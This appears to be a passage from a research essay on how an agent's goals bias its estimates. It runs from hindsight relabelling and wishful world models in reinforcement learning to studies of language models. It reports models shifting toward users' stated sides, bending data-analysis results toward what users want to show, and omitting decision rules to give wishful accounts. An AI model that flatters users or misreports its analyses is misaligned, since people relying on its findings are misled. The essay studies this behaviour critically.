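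*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Hindsight Experience Replay has no such bias in deterministic environments, which include many robotics simulators. It compares the bias in other environments to hindsight bias in people. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by importance sampling, which reweights records to undo the effect of how they were selected. This raised success rates in a range of environments that involve chance.

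A simpler correction would be to count every lift trip as an attempt to reach the workshop, whether or not it ended there. That gives the correct rate of 50 successes in 100 trips. But an agent with thousands of possible goals would then store mostly failures, losing the frequent successes that relabelling is meant to provide.

### Training a model to raise return

Neither of these methods involves an explicit world model. Designers who do build one usually train it to predict, but a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, therefore train the model and the policy together on a single objective. For one decision with a positive return *R*, the objective amounts to

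$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\left[\log R(s')+\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}\right]$$

where *p* is the true transition function and *q* is the model. The first term favours models that predict outcomes with high returns. The second penalises the model for departing from the truth. Since the true probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's predictions estimates this penalty.

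The best model under this objective is not the accurate one. It multiplies each outcome's true probability by its return and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q^*(s')=\frac{p(s')\,R(s')}{\sum_{x}p(x)\,R(x)}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's goal makes the workshop worth 4 and the yard worth 1. The ramp leads to the workshop with probability 0.8, but the best model's estimate is 3.2/3.4, or 0.94. If the values are swapped, the estimate is 0.5.

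These estimates need not mislead the policy. The objective cannot exceed the logarithm of the true average return, which is log 3.4, or 1.22, in the first case. The wishful model reaches this limit, while an accurate model would score 1.11. The penalty cancels the optimism, so a policy that maximises the objective still picks the action with the best true average. In longer tasks, the simple objective can fall below the true value. Eysenbach and colleagues derive a version that closes this gap, but it may need a model that remembers earlier steps, and they did not build one.

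Experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues show the predicted optimism. In a 10-by-10 grid, the environment replaced half of the agent's moves with random ones. The learned model skewed its predictions of these random moves towards the goal, and the agent solved the task faster than a standard method that had the correct model. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. The simulator is deterministic, so an ideal version of the method would have learned the true physics. They attribute the error to the network's limited capacity. In the robotics tasks, they had also removed the penalty that protects against optimism from the policy's reward, because it discouraged exploration.

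They then moved the goal in the grid to three new places and trained new policies with the optimistic model. For two of these goals, the results were about the same as with the true dynamics. For the third, which was similar to the original goal but hard to reach, only the optimistic model led to a solution. A wishful model can therefore be useful for other goals, at least nearby ones. The only new goal that differed much from the original was easy, so this was not a severe test.

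### Errors that every goal rewards

If the jointly trained model receives the goal as an input, it can learn a different distortion for each goal. Otherwise, it has to use a single distortion that compromises between the goals. In the one-step case, if the agent takes the action equally often under each goal, the best shared model multiplies each outcome's probability by the geometric mean of that outcome's returns under the different goals. Suppose the robot can now also get stuck on the ramp.

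| Result of taking the ramp | True probability | Return if the goal is the workshop | Return if the goal is the yard | Best shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.70 | 8 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Yard | 0.20 | 2 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Stuck | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The workshop is the better outcome for one goal and the yard for the other, so the model keeps the true ratio between their probabilities, 3.5 to 1. But getting stuck is bad for both goals, and the model lowers its probability from 10% to 3%. Adding a thousand more delivery goals would not correct this estimate if getting stuck were bad for all of them.

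In other kinds of training too, varied goals remove an error only if it lowers the score on at least one of them. For example, developers train language models on a huge variety of tasks, but often score the answers with human raters or with models that imitate them. If raters prefer answers that match their expectations, agreeing with them earns reward on medical questions, legal questions and book reviews alike. Allen and Peterson (2026) suggest in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that training may reward models in this way for responding to implied preferences. Tasks with an objective score, such as writing a program that must pass tests, could penalize agreement, but a model might learn to be accurate on those tasks and agreeable on the rest.

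Language models make this error on many kinds of task. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to take sides in disputes, and changed only which side the user claimed to be on. On average, this shifted GPT-4.1's preference toward the user's side by 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds of choosing that side by about 11,000. The average shift was 16.10 logits in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

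*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on mathematical problems that contained a contradiction, and GPT-5.2 gave sycophantic responses to 36% of them. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time, regardless of context or model. These figures fit the argument about graders, but none of the three studies varied how the models were trained, so they do not show that grading is the cause.

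### Does the estimate move with the goal?

A direct way to test for wishful estimates is to change the goal while keeping the evidence fixed, then measure the estimate. Allen and Peterson did this with 14 language models. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and had the models analyse the data by writing and running code. In one version of the prompt, the user wanted to find out whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the others, the user wanted to show that they do, or that they don't. Allen and Peterson had built an average rise of 4.17% by the end of the period into the data, and a sound but simpler analysis would find about 2%.

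Half of the 2,160 responses were on the same data relabelled as sales at retail stores. Among the models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt, asking for a rise generally increased the estimate, and asking for no rise pushed it towards zero. Greater capability did not make the estimates more neutral, and the push towards zero was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models tested.

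It is less clear whether the models' beliefs changed. "I want to show" is partly an instruction, and a model could follow it by reporting selectively. The researchers also counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a change in the write-up could look like a change in the estimate.

In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, running each 20 times under a neutral prompt. Prompts that gave the agents a prior opinion shifted some choices of method but had no meaningful effect on their estimates or conclusions. An explicit request to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's conclusions without a comparable change in its estimates. The same request had little effect on Codex.

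*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that the request raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, and that the agent omitted its decision rule rather than loosening it. This suggests that an agent can keep its estimates fairly neutral and still give a wishful account of them. A test that covers only the final answer would miss the difference.

Debates offer another test, because the two sides want opposite results and their chances of winning must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models and privately asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% before either side had seen the other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. Models debating copies of themselves started with an average estimate of 64.1%.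 When told that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% but rose to 57.1% by the last round.

A model might give a high figure for its chance of winning because winning is its goal, or because it overrates any outcome that a question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, provide some evidence for the second explanation, although they interpret it differently. They asked 16 models for the percentage chance of success in 60 scenarios and, separately, for the chance of failure. To score each model, they added its two answers for each scenario, subtracted 100, and averaged the results. They call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

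But the positive scores show only that most models give success and failure a combined chance of more than 100%, which is not a measure of optimism. A model that answers 60% to both questions scores +20 without favouring success. If a model instead overestimates every chance of success by 10 points and underestimates every chance of failure by 10, it is optimistic but scores 0. The relabelled records similarly make both of the robot's destinations look too likely.

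The other results in *OptimismBench* are easier to interpret. The models could report a probability they had been given, since the score was zero when the scenario stated the true rate. Changing whether the outcome would happen to "you", a friend or a stranger moved the score by less than 2 points in the two models tested. Training after the initial prediction stage lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

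Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, also report a null result. They reran four experiments on politically motivated reasoning with ten models, and none closely matched the human pattern. This is weak evidence of neutrality, since a model could respond to motives differently from people. The experiments also measured opinions about policies and arguments instead of probabilities, and some models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of several comparisons.

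All these tests rely on a model's stated estimates, which may differ from the estimates that guide its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the diagnosis, an observer who had that probability could not predict the true diagnosis any better by also seeing the decision. Seeing the decision did improve predictions, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

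Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's answers, usefully predicts how the model answers new prompts. This is some evidence of a stable estimate behind the answers, though an estimate that is stable across prompts could still change with the model's goal.

None of these studies compares models trained on few goals with models trained on many, so they cannot show whether training on more goals makes estimates more neutral. A better experiment would train the same kind of agent on one goal, ten goals and a thousand goals in an environment that involves chance, then check whether each agent's internal estimates change with its goal. It would also need to include goals that reward opposite results from the same action, and to test for errors that none of the training goals penalize.
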